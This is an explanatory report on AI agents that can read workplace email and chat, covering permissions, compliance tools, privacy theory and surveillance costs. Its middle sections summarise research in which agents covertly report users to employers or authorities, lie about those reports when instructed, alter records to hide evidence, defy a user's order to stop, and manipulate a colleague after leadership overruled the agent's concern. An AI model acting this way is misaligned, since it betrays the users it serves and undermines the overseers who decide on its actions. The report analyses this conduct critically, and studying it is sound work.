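# AI Agents with Access to Employee Communications: Surveillance, Leverage and the Law

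## How AI agents come to read employees' messages

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search, read, write and send as well as answer questions. In an office, those tools usually give it access to employees' email, chat, calendars and shared documents. Employers install agents to do useful work, such as telling someone back from a two-week holiday what the team decided, based on several hundred messages. But an agent can use the same access to answer questions about the people who wrote the messages, which raises problems of privacy, bargaining power and employment law.

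Those problems have older names. Monitoring is the regular collection of information about what workers do, and algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or in part. Neither requires an AI agent. Privacy International's *WFH*, a 2022 investigation by the campaign group and a student at University College London, found features in Office 365 that could give an employer access to all communications and activity on Microsoft's services without staff knowing. An administrator could pick out one person and see how long they had spent on calls, how many messages they had exchanged and how many meetings they had attended. Because these were only counts, somebody still had to read the messages to learn what they said, and an agent now does that reading.

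Most office workers do not yet have such an agent, but the number who do is rising fast. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid seats for Microsoft 365, the company's bundle of email, chat and office programs. Copilot, Microsoft's add-on assistant for the bundle, had 30 million paid users in the previous quarterly report, or roughly one seat in sixteen, up from 20 million a quarter earlier (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft gave no new total in October 2026, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Copilot's daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

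Figures for other products are less reliable. Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, has an assistant called Slackbot. Slack's *How Salesforce Built the AI Agent 85,000+ Employees Can’t Live Without* says that 80% of the Salesforce employees who use Slackbot do so daily, but this is marketing copy about the vendor's own staff. According to Microsoft data cited in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents. A company with one agent in one department counts towards that share, so it is a poor guide to how many people's messages agents can read.

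### Connectors, indexes and permissions

To answer questions from a firm's messages, an agent needs a connector, an index and permissions. The connector lets it fetch material from another system, such as customer records or a calendar. The index is a catalogue that software prepares in advance so that searches take moments. The permissions determine which parts of the catalogue the agent can use to answer a given question.

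The index matches text by meaning as well as by wording. Microsoft converts text into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's work also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". In the same way, a search about pregnancy could turn up a message that mentions only a due date. Microsoft turns this index on for every Copilot customer, and administrators cannot turn it off, although they can exclude individual document sites.

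When an employee types a question, Copilot searches the index and the firm's data for relevant passages that the employee has the right to open. It sends these to the language model along with the question. The model writes an answer, and Copilot runs a further check against the firm's data before showing it. Slack works similarly. Its ranking software picks out the relevant messages, and the model retains nothing after handling the request. The model therefore stores no file on any employee. What it can reveal about an employee depends on whose permissions apply when somebody asks.

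Ana is a hypothetical engineer at a firm of 1,000 people that uses Microsoft 365 for email and Slack for chat. In one month she emails a colleague, Ben, that she is pregnant, answers a recruiter from her work address, and compares salaries with some co-workers, first in a Slack channel open to the whole firm and then in a group direct message. Her manager takes part in none of these conversations, but their contents could reach him by four routes.

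### Delegated access

Under delegated access, an agent can see only what its user is already allowed to see. Copilot and Slackbot both work this way. Anyone who has either product can ask it questions, and all members of a Slack workspace can use Slackbot by default.

These agents can still read a great deal. According to Slack, Slackbot can read all public channels, plus any private channels and direct messages the asker belongs to. It can also check the asker's calendar and search connected systems, and its "deep research" setting takes up to about ten minutes to compile a report from all of these. Copilot's index covers the asker's own mailbox but not shared mailboxes or those a colleague has delegated. Other agents need not have this limit. Microsoft offers outside applications a permission called Mail.Read.Shared, which covers any mail the user can open, including shared mail. A manager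 with rights over Ana's mailbox while she is on leave could use a different agent to read it.

In the ordinary case, Ana's manager asks Slackbot what the engineers have been unhappy about this month. The answer includes the start of the salary discussion, which took place in an open channel, and may link to the original posts. He could have found them by scrolling if he had thought to look. He can't see the group direct message. He also can't see the emails to Ben and the recruiter unless a copy is somewhere he can open, and John reports that employees can often see far more than anyone intended.

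The remaining records are all tied to the person who asked, and Ana can see none of them. Microsoft keeps the question and the answer in a hidden folder of the manager's mailbox. According to Microsoft, its audit log shows who used Copilot, when and where, and which files the answer drew on. Slack discards summaries and search answers when the user closes them, keeps its recaps of recent activity for 90 days, and leaves conversations with Slackbot in the user's history.

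### Organisation-wide access

An agent can also have its own identity. Microsoft sells a product for this called Agent 365, and Millward reports that thousands of organisations now use a licence that includes it. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the product gives each agent an account with a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisational chart. Colleagues can mention the agent in a chat as they would a person. The agent may act on behalf of a user, which is delegated access again. It may also sign in as itself with the permissions the firm has granted it, in which case the rights of the person asking no longer limit what it can read.

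Permissions to read email can be very broad. The delegated form of Microsoft's Mail.Read permission lets a program read the signed-in user's mailbox, while the application form lets it, in Microsoft's words, "read mail in all mailboxes without a signed-in user". An administrator must consent to the application form and can limit it to particular mailboxes.

Microsoft puts tighter limits on the accounts it designs for agents, barring them from powers such as managing every user account, even where an administrator would agree. It is unclear whether the bar covers reading everyone's mail. Microsoft describes the blocked permissions as those that reach beyond a single user or involve administrative control, but says that tenant-wide read access (access across one customer's whole organisation) "might be fine for certain data". Its examples of blocked permissions do not include Mail.Read. Either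 way, a firm that registers its agent as an ordinary application needs only the administrator's consent to give it this access.

ChatGPT's workspace agents, which staff build and share with their teams, can produce a similar result through a different mechanism. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent running inside ChatGPT can use the connection of the employee who is asking. In Slack, it generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or that its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause for each person to sign in. Anyone who can call on the agent in that channel then gets answers from whatever the builder connected. If a personnel officer builds an agent to plan parental leave and connects it to her own mailbox, the agent can draw on her correspondence to answer anyone in the channel. Administrators can restrict who publishes agents with shared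 connections. By default, OpenAI also requires human approval for actions that write, such as sending an email, but not for reading.

This is much worse for Ana. Suppose the firm runs a staffing agent with access to every mailbox and lets managers use it. If her manager asks who on his team may leave or need cover next year, the agent can use both the reply to the recruiter and the email to Ben. It can't read the group direct message unless someone connects it to private Slack conversations.

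The record of an agent's activity can be thorough. OpenAI gives employers each agent's configuration, a log of every change to it and a trace of every run, and it exports its compliance logs as files that nobody can alter afterwards. An auditor would need the trace when the agent uses its own connection, because the mail system then records that the agent's account opened Ana's mailbox, and the manager's name appears, if anywhere, in the agent's log.

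### Compliance access

Employers can also search messages without relying on the permissions of individual staff. Firms must be able to respond to lawsuits, regulators and harassment complaints, so vendors supply tools that search everyone's accounts. Compliance officers, lawyers and security staff normally control these tools, and line managers have to ask them for information. Salesforce suggests internal investigations and "HR needs" as further uses.

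According to Slack's *Export your workspace data*, the top two plans, Business+ and Enterprise, offer exports of private channels and direct messages. Owners of an Enterprise account can also use a separate interface, the Discovery API, to send the organisation's full history to an outside archive, including edited and deleted messages that retention rules have preserved. The history also includes conversations with Slackbot, although Slack tells Slackbot's users that "your interactions are private". That is a fair description of their privacy from co-workers, but it is misleading about their privacy from their employer. Slack leaves it to the account's owners to make sure that employment agreements, company policies and the law allow the use.

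Microsoft's equivalent is Purview, a suite of compliance tools that now also covers the questions employees ask AI agents. Auditing of Copilot needs no extra setup if a firm already has auditing switched on, and Microsoft keeps the logs for 180 days by default. Microsoft's pages are unclear about whether those logs contain the questions themselves. The clearest account is *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on the company's security blog. The audit log shows that an exchange took place, but investigators have to get the text through eDiscovery, a tool for finding and exporting evidence, which searches the hidden folder in the user's mailbox. An investigator who finds one matching message can also retrieve the rest of the conversation from the twelve hours before and after it.

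Microsoft Purview can scan Copilot prompts and responses for harassment, threats or "unethical behavior". It replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, but members of one designated role group can read the full text. Copilot also saves "memories", notes about a user that it draws on later. These remain after the original conversation is deleted, until the user or an administrator removes them. Legal holds, which preserve other material for a lawsuit, do not apply to them.

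An investigator who searched Ana's accounts would find the email to Ben, the reply to the recruiter and the entire salary discussion, including the group message. If she had asked Copilot how to tell a manager about a pregnancy, the investigator would find that too. Only procedure keeps her manager from reading all this. Someone with the right role has to open a case, choose her mailbox and run the search, and the case is evidence that somebody looked.

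### Personal agents

Employees can themselves give an AI agent access to messages by connecting an outside assistant to a work account. The delegated form of the Mail.Read permission does not require an administrator's consent, so employees can let the assistant read their work mailbox unless the firm has set a stricter policy. If they also grant a permission called offline_access, the assistant can keep reading when they are not using it. Their consent also gives the assistant access to the messages other people have sent them.

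Clutch, a company that publishes reviews of business services, surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. Human Resources Director's *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (2026) reports that 64% had tried to build their own AI agent, and 95% of those had succeeded. Of the successful builders, 91% said the agent had access to company data and 49% said it had access to employee or HR data. About three in ten of everyone surveyed had therefore built an agent that could see information about colleagues, though the exact share is uncertain. The published figures do not separate agents built with the employer's tools from agents on private accounts. Of all respondents, 71% said their employer encouraged them to build agents.

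Suppose Ben has connected an assistant to his work mailbox. It can now read Ana's news about her pregnancy. Ana never agreed to this, and the firm may not know about it. Her manager cannot question Ben's assistant, so he would learn of the pregnancy only by accident. For example, Ben might ask for a draft note on spring staffing and send it without reading it closely, although it mentions Ana's leave. Such slips are fairly common. In the Clutch survey, 49% reported that their agent had sent something it should not have.

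The company that runs the assistant holds the conversation, while the employer's own systems record little more than the fact that Ben granted the permission. Purview can warn or block staff who paste sensitive text into outside AI sites from a managed Windows computer. Those controls aren't triggered when an assistant with Mail.Read collects messages directly from Microsoft's servers, because nobody pastes anything.

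## When access becomes surveillance

A firm can give an agent access to every mailbox it owns without watching anyone, because access is only the ability to read. Access becomes monitoring when the agent regularly collects information from those mailboxes, and monitoring becomes surveillance when somebody directs it at particular people or behaviour to influence, judge or control them.

Suppose the staffing agent at Ana's firm can open the engineers' mailboxes. The same permissions allow ordinary use, monitoring and surveillance. If the agent opens Ana's mailbox only to find a date for a project meeting, the firm is using its access. If it sends her manager a weekly count of the emails each engineer has answered, the firm is monitoring the engineers. If the manager has it list everyone who has written to a recruiter so that he can pass them over for promotion, he is surveilling them.

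These cases differ mostly in purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A considerate manager and a manager who wants pregnant women off his team might both ask who will need cover next spring, and their requests would look the same in the log.

Agents also blur the line between access and surveillance more than older tools did. A firm that wanted to watch its staff once had to install something to collect data, such as cameras or keystroke loggers, and staff could object to the installation. An agent works from messages the firm already stores for ordinary reasons, and its index updates as new ones arrive. The regular part of surveillance therefore continues whether or not anyone is curious about the staff, and one typed sentence is enough to direct it at someone. A single question about Ana draws on months of continuous collection. It seems more accurate to count that collection as part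 of the act, even though the question alone is too irregular to meet the literal definition of monitoring, let alone surveillance.

### The argument that machines cannot invade privacy

If reading by a machine harms no one's privacy, little of this matters until a person looks at the results. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made a well-known version of that argument in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). He was defending the National Security Agency, which had been intercepting Americans' communications outside the statute that governs such surveillance.

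He reasoned that the agency collects far too much for people to read, so computers first sift it for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. In his view, this sifting cannot invade privacy, because a computer is "not a sentient being", and it even protects privacy by keeping most of the material from reaching intelligence officers. He thought the only valid reason to stop officers from reading the rest was the fear that they might use it to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He considered this danger remote, because American government leaks so much that the press would soon expose the abuse.

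Applied to an office, the argument is that people lose privacy only when a person learns something about them. An agent is not a person, so Ana loses no privacy when an agent indexes her email to Ben or reads it while looking for something else. This is more plausible than it may sound, because spam filters have read people's email for decades and few people feel that a spam filter knows them.

An agent does a different job from the computers Posner described, which passed a small share of records to an officer and held back the rest. An agent passes on what the records contain. When Ana's manager asks the agent who may need cover, he learns that she is pregnant without reading any of her messages. It used to be fair to assume that if no person had read a letter, no person had learned what was in it, but that assumption is false with an agent.

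His reassurance about misuse doesn't carry over to the workplace either. It depends on rival politicians, leaks and a competitive press, and a firm has little of any of these. Ana cannot see what her manager asked, and no newspaper is likely to take an interest. Posner presented the agency as filling gaps in the country's defences. *Posner forgets himself* (2005), a same-day reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, instead described officials who put everyone under surveillance because they could. A firm that has already paid for the agent and the index faces the same temptation.

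### Access accounts and control accounts

Philosophers of privacy disagree about the premise that someone loses privacy only when another person learns something about them. Those who hold an access account more or less accept it, and think Ana's privacy shrinks when somebody gets information about her. Those who hold a control account think privacy means having a say over who gets the information, so they think Ana's privacy shrinks as soon as her employer can get an answer whenever it likes, even if it never asks.

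Both accounts have awkward implications. If a firm puts a camera in a changing room and never plays back the recording, the access account implies that nobody has lost any privacy yet, which sounds wrong. Its defenders can reply that the firm has wronged its staff in another way, by exposing them to a serious risk and taking a power over them that it should not have. The control account does count the camera as a loss of privacy, but it implies losses nearly everywhere. IT administrators have been able to open staff mailboxes for as long as offices have had email, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody in an office has had any private correspondence in all that time. The control account also makes it hard to explain how people lose privacy by sharing their own secrets. If Ana announces her pregnancy in a channel open to the whole firm, she has controlled the information perfectly but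 has less privacy than before.

Someone who holds the access account will want the audit log, which can show whether anyone asked about Ana, while someone who holds the control account will want the list of permissions and won't be satisfied by a clean log. Agents bring the two views closer together, though. When finding something out took days of reading, a person could have access to a fact and still be unlikely to learn it. If it takes one question, even someone who holds the access account has reason to treat the ability to ask as nearly as serious as getting the answer.

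Machine reading can do harm whichever account is right, because agents can also act on what they read. Suppose the staffing agent works out Ana's due date from her email and leaves her off a project that starts in spring, without any person learning anything. A defender of the access account would call this discrimination rather than a loss of privacy, and may be right about the word, but Ana has still lost the project because a machine read her mail.

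### Benioff's question to Slackbot

Fast Company's *Your boss’s AI may already be reading your Slack messages* reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, told the All-In podcast he can ask Slackbot, an AI agent, any question about the company, such as "What are my employees upset about?" He also said of the direct messages and channels of firms that use Slack, "we're reading that now through the AI". A Salesforce representative then told Business Insider that he meant public, companywide channels, not private messages.

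The correction is consistent with Slackbot's delegated access, which covers Benioff's own direct messages but not those between two engineers. His remark about direct messages was either imprecise or referred only to each user's own messages.

The machine-reading argument can't help Benioff, because he asked in order to learn something and then learned it. Salesforce instead argued that he learned only what he was free to read. That is true, and it matters somewhat, since people who post in a channel open to tens of thousands of colleagues have chosen a large audience. But no chief executive reads everything that 85,000 people write. Benioff said as much while praising the product: "Slackbot is reading stuff that, you know, nobody knew what was happening." If nobody knew, he had learned nothing from being allowed to read those channels until he had the agent. Whether the staff have grounds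 for complaint then depends on what they could expect when they posted. This is the subject of the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow as the norms of its original setting allow.

Was it surveillance? He asked about staff in general, apparently to decide what to work on, since another of his examples was the top three things he needed to focus on. If he asks regularly, that is monitoring, possibly of a useful kind. His question does single out a behaviour, complaining, but nothing in his account suggests he wanted to control it. However, he could ask who is most upset without further permission, and the staff would have no way of knowing he had asked.

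This uncertainty can itself change what employees say. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told CNBC that message monitoring has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* advises readers to vent to co-workers offline, or at least off the company's Slack. If Salesforce's employees take that advice, Benioff will no longer see the complaints he was asking about.

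### Agents that report on their own users

Benioff's agent told him about other people. An employer can also set up an agent to report on the person it is helping. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calls this agentic surveillance and defines it formally.

The definition compares two runs of one agent. Any agent an organisation deploys has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the organisation writes and the user normally doesn't see. Let the agent do some task for a user, such as summarising a folder. Then add a surveillance instruction to the system prompt and let it do the same task again. The agent is surveillant if both of these hold:

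- Pr[the new run contains an exfiltration] ≥ δ
- d(new answer, old answer) ≤ ε

An exfiltration is any action that sends content from the session to a recipient outside the trust boundary of the user's task. The first line requires this to happen at some rate δ above zero. In the second, d measures how much two answers differ and ε is a small number. The agent therefore passes on what it has seen at least some of the time, but the user sees no sign of this because the summary is practically the same as before.

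The definition does not depend on motive, which makes it broader than the ordinary idea of surveillance. Jeong and colleagues intend it to cover an agent that alerts a regulator to a dangerous factory, and they leave the question of whether a particular report is justified to a separate analysis. The definition is also narrower than the ordinary idea in one way, since it excludes what Benioff did because he was the user and the information went to him.

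They describe individual cases along four dimensions:

- **Trigger.** The agent may report on a schedule, when it finds something specific, or when it predicts something. On Ana's laptop, it might write to her manager every Friday, when the recruiter's email arrives, or when her behaviour suggests that she is about to resign.
- **Scope.** An internal report stays within the organisation, while an external one goes to, say, a regulator or a newspaper.
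- **Objective.** The recipient may use the report protectively, to prevent harm to others, or for monitoring in its own interest.
- **Covertness.** Beyond giving no proper notice, the agent may hide the record of its actions or lie about them.

The researchers demonstrated this among themselves using Claude Cowork, an office agent from the AI company Anthropic. In their imagined scenario, a PhD student's supervisor controls the agent's settings. When the student asks for a summary of outstanding tasks, a hidden instruction has the agent send the summary to the supervisor over Slack and mention "career growth opportunities". The agent finds a job offer from a start-up among the student's files and tells the supervisor about it. The researchers needed only a few revisions of the instructions to get this to work.

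### SurveilBench

Jeong and colleagues built SurveilBench to measure how readily different models do this. It consists of 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, universities and police forces. Of these, 303 contain something an agent might report, and 27 are innocent variants. Each scenario is a folder of eleven files: five that contain the evidence, five routine ones such as newsletters and expense reminders, and a contact list that can include managers, lawyers, regulators and journalists. GPT-5.5 wrote all 3,630 documents for about $275.

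The reportable scenarios fall into three groups. Ninety involve a risk to the public and are adapted from real events such as Purdue Pharma's marketing of opioids. Another 105 concern matters an organisation would normally handle itself, such as an employee running a personal project on company computers. The remaining 108 concern private life or matters only loosely connected with work, including job hunting, political activity, religious affiliation and planning a holiday in working hours. In this last group, the agent has to infer the facts from browser histories, calendars and chats because no document states them directly.

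The agent's task was always to summarise the user's documents, and it had tools for sending email and writing files. The researchers ran ten models three times on each scenario. At first the system prompt contained only general instructions, with nothing about reporting anyone.

Six of the ten models sent reports anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in a small share of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. The paper's abstract gives a range of "at least 3–30%", which is too low for its results on GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini sent none, although OpenAI's content filter blocked the two GPT models on 35 scenarios. Nobody had instructed these agents to conduct surveillance, so their reports fall outside the formal definition, though the paper calls them surveillance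 too.

Much of this reporting concerned serious harm, and many people would approve of it. Reporting is harder to defend in the private cases. GLM 5.1 told someone inside the organisation about an employee's private affairs in 19% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to a government body about the employee in 61% of runs. It did so in every run in the middle group, where the offence might be a personal project on a company machine.

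Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported employers, writing to a government body about the employer's monitoring of staff in 36% of the runs on private matters. One subject line read "referral: potential surveillance of protected labor activity", and some messages went to addresses that were not on the contact list. The other models rarely did anything similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported employees even more often than employers, so this behavior was not a safeguard for workers. It seems to have been quick to see misconduct in whatever it read.

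The word "unprompted" also needs qualifying, because the general instructions told the agent to carry out tasks according to its values and every folder held a list of people to contact. An office assistant without those instructions or contact lists would probably report less.

#### What a twelve-dollar prompt did

The researchers then wrote a system prompt in favour of surveillance and used software to improve it. One model proposed changes, Sonnet 4.6 ran with each version on a small set of scenarios, and the software kept the versions that caught more reportable cases without raising false alarms. This took a few rounds and cost less than $12.

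With the finished prompt, nine of the ten models reported between 75% and 97% of the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 mini reported fewer than 20%. The models also chose recipients more sensibly, sending most reports of public danger outside the organisation and nearly all others to the employer. The software had tuned the prompt only on Sonnet 4.6, but the prompt also worked on models from other companies, so an employer who changes supplier may not have to tune a new one.

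The quality of the summaries hardly changed when the agent also emailed a report. In the public-risk scenarios, those runs scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 lower than runs without a report. The drop was larger when the agent wrote an extra file. An employee reading the summary would have had little reason to suspect that the agent had done anything else.

The false-alarm results look less reassuring than the paper suggests. In its 27 innocent scenarios, most models never reported anyone, and the rest did so less than 10% of the time. But the software had tuned the prompt on those same 27 scenarios, so they are a poor test of it. Even if a model made no false reports in 27 new scenarios, its true error rate could still be about one in ten. At that rate, the employer at Ana's firm of 1,000 could receive false reports on up to a hundred people.

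Employees also cannot protect themselves by asking the agent what it has reported. Jeong and colleagues had a user ask for a yes or no answer on whether the agent had contacted anyone about the data. The four models they tested answered truthfully every time. But when the system prompt told the agent to reply that it had handled all data in compliance with the organisation's policies, the models admitted to fewer than 10% of their reports. Default honesty is still useful, because an employer who wants the agent to lie has to write the instruction down, where a court or a union might find it. Jeong and colleagues also show that users can block or misdirect many of these reports by the way they word their requests, but they expect employers to keep the advantage.

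### SnitchBench and WhistleBench

Two earlier benchmarks tested something narrower, whether an agent will alert outsiders when it finds evidence of a grave crime. Interest began with Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, which disclosed that the model might contact the authorities about wrongdoing if instructed to take initiative. Theo Browne, a developer, then built SnitchBench to see whether other companies' models did the same. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the test, in which the agent keeps logs for a drug company that is hiding deaths in a clinical trial. When given email, a log-writing tool and instructions to act boldly, the models overall contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4, contacted the government every time, and o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

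Willison attributed the result to one passage of the system prompt, which tells the agent to "act boldly in service of your values" even when that conflicts with routine procedure. A model given this instruction, evidence of a crime and an email tool will usually send the email. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a strange enough setup is poor evidence of how models behave in ordinary use but can still be good evidence that someone who wants the behaviour can get it. The same distinction applies to SurveilBench, where the first set of results concerns ordinary behaviour and the twelve-dollar prompt concerns what an employer could obtain.

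WhistleBench has five scenarios and SnitchBench has four. WhistleBench also counts writing a file without authorisation as reporting, and it varies the task difficulty, moral framing, instructions and available tools. Jeong and colleagues reran four models on both benchmarks, and on real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent contacted a government body. For SurveilBench, it covers only the public-risk scenarios.

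| Model | SurveilBench | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.0 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 20.0 | 88.8 | 14.3 |

The paper concludes that the Gemini models report most, but its claim that the models behave consistently across these tests is hard to accept. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is consistent. Sonnet 4.6 ranges from 0% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes last on two of the tests and second on the other two. For most models, the reporting rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model, so it should not be read as a forecast of what a model would do in a particular office.

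### Later models and real workplaces

Vendors have since replaced the models in SurveilBench. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a search for bad behaviour by agents in simulated workplaces, provides some evidence on slightly later models. In one simulation, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and its leadership has told the agent to drop its objections. The researchers ran this simulation 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the agent itself then leaked confidential information. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six models did so once, and the other six, including the newer Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, never did.

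That rate is much lower than SurveilBench would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in one run of 20. The settings differ, most obviously because here a person in charge had reviewed the matter and said no. Zero leaks in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by the results because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models.

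Another of their simulations comes closer to an agent reporting on its user. Marcus is winding up his start-up and has quietly paid himself $35,000 that his investors should know about. In 13 of 20 runs GPT-5.5, the agent on his laptop, altered company records in ways that could hide evidence of the payment. In at least one other run it went through his files, told the lawyer handling the closure what it had found, and warned the investors after Marcus had ordered it to stop. The researchers think it should only have refused to help, because an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt cannot take back such a message. OpenAI's published rules for its models likewise forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality".

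The most detailed case involves an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant called Atlas with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. After leadership rejected Atlas's safety concern and the system blocked its attempts to reach outsiders, Atlas considered its colleagues one by one in its private reasoning. It settled on Jenny, a junior researcher it judged "scared but possibly willing to act", gave her the evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. Even if its cause was good, Atlas used what it knew about a colleague to act through her, and no person had asked it to. In earlier work by the same lead researcher, models blackmailed a fictional executive.

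A fair objection to all of these simulations is that researchers can build them to produce "a particular outcome", as Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*This is AI out of control*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic has an incentive to portray language models as dangerous. The objection is strongest against claims about what agents will do on their own. It is weaker against the finding that a simple prompt turns an agent into an informer, because an employer who wants an informer will also set things up to get one.

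Newer models may resist such prompts better. Jeong and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for its later Fable 5 shows Anthropic's models refusing most of a mixed set of harmful tasks, some involving surveillance. But a model that refuses an open request to spy may still follow a bland instruction about escalation, and in Jeong and colleagues' own tests the optimised prompt overcame the reluctance of both Claude models.

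In mid-2026 the researchers knew of no documented case of an employer using an agent covertly in this way. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the employer writes the instructions, holds the logs and can control what the agent says. Employers who want to read staff email can already use the compliance tools that Microsoft and Slack sell, which may also explain the lack of cases. An agent would add access to material those tools weren't built to search, such as files on a laptop, browser history and whatever the employee tells the agent while asking for help.

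## What cheap reading and inference do to privacy

Most of what people write at work has stayed private because finding and reading it took too much effort. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. The phrase became established through *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the rap sheets the FBI kept on more than 24 million people, which listed their arrests, charges and convictions.

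A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group wanted the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that because arrests and convictions are public events, Medico had almost no privacy left to protect. The Court refused the request because it saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It also reasoned that nobody would have spent federal money compiling and indexing these files if the facts in them had been freely available.

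The Court relied partly on an older case that is closer to office life. The Air Force Academy had posted summaries of its disciplinary cases on 40 bulletin boards, usually without names. The justices still worried that former colleagues might recognise a cadet years after most people had forgotten the matter. Ana's remarks about pay, in a Slack channel open to her whole firm, are in a similar position. Anyone at the firm could read them that week, and hardly anyone will remember them a year later, but a manager could still find them by asking Slackbot.

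The ruling interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what the federal government must release, so it gives Ana no rights against her employer. It is relevant here for the idea that a fact can be formally available to everyone and still be private in practice.

### Obscurity, aggregation and inference

When obscurity fails, someone can find a message that used to be too much trouble to look for. The legal scholar Daniel Solove uses the term "aggregation" for gathering scattered information about a person, which can reveal more than the separate pieces did. The justices made the same point when they wrote that the power of a compilation "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". Inference goes further and produces a conclusion that no single message states.

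Suppose Ana emails Ben that she is pregnant. If an agent finds the email in a few seconds, she loses only the obscurity that came from its being hard to find, because the email states the fact outright. If the agent lists everything she has written this year about pay, workload and recruiters, it has aggregated her messages, but the list contains only her own words. If it concludes from the list that she will resign by June, it has made an inference. These often happen together, but an agent may need only one message to make an inference, such as a request to move a meeting because of a scan.

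*InferPriv* (2026), which tests what AI assistants' messages reveal about their users, separates reading from inferring quite sharply. A second model sees one outgoing message and gets up to three guesses at a private fact about the user. Guessing that the user needs transport or a particular meal does not count, because that is already in the message. The guess must be about the reason for the request.

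The distinction matters because a message the agent finds is at least something Ana wrote, while an inference can be false. She may have written to the recruiter to turn him down. Restricting access to her mailbox protects the email to Ben, but it doesn't stop an agent from drawing conclusions from messages she sent to the manager himself. Some of those conclusions, such as guesses about pregnancy or union membership, may count as specially protected data under European law.

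### The price of reading everything

Suppose each of the 1,000 people at Ana's firm sends 120 messages a day on 250 working days a year. That makes 30 million messages a year. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 250,000 hours, or 125 people working full time for a year. If each reader cost $50,000 a year, the firm would pay $6.25 million to have a year's messages read.

Companies that sell language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. At 100 tokens a message, the year's messages come to 3 billion tokens, so the bill is 3,000 times the model's price per million tokens.

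*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough ceiling for that price. It describes an agent that compiles profiles of people from public web pages. Running on GPT-4o, the agent used about 332,000 tokens per person and cost under $3, or less than about $9 per million tokens. At $9, reading the whole firm's messages would cost $27,000, or $27 per employee. GPT-4o is an old model and current prices vary a lot, but the price would have to be more than 200 times as high before human readers became cheaper. The model's written answers would add to the cost, but not on that scale.

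The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old methods, because investigators searched for keywords instead of reading everything. Twenty years ago, a search for "pregnant" would have found the email to Ben, but it would have missed a message that mentioned only a due date. It would also have returned messages about other people's pregnancies, which somebody would have had to sort.

Ana sends 30,000 messages a year, which would take a person 250 hours to read, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. An employer with a serious suspicion could always pay for that, but it could not pay to have everyone's messages read, so it needed some reason to pick Ana. A model can read her messages for $27, so the employer can now read everyone's without a reason to single her out. A manager's question to Copilot or Slackbot costs even less, because the model reads only a few passages and the firm has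 already paid for the seat.

### Files that too many people can open

Mistakes in permissions also used to stay hidden because finding the exposed files took effort. Companies share files with the whole staff by accident, create public links and forget them, and leave people in groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot, which applies existing permissions even when they are wrong.

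*Spying Begins at Work*, an article by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, describes an employee who asked her company's assistant about herself: "How is Elizabeth doing at work?" It produced a salary review she had never seen and a performance review that her managers had not yet released. She also asked what one colleague was working on and where another was at that moment, and got answers. Korn Ferry doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, but the explanation is convincing. Firms usually lock their personnel systems but are less careful with the drafts that managers copy out of them, and a mid-size company might have tens of thousands of shared sites going back more than a decade. Cleaning up these sites is hard because some belong to programs that the IT department no longer knows how to open.

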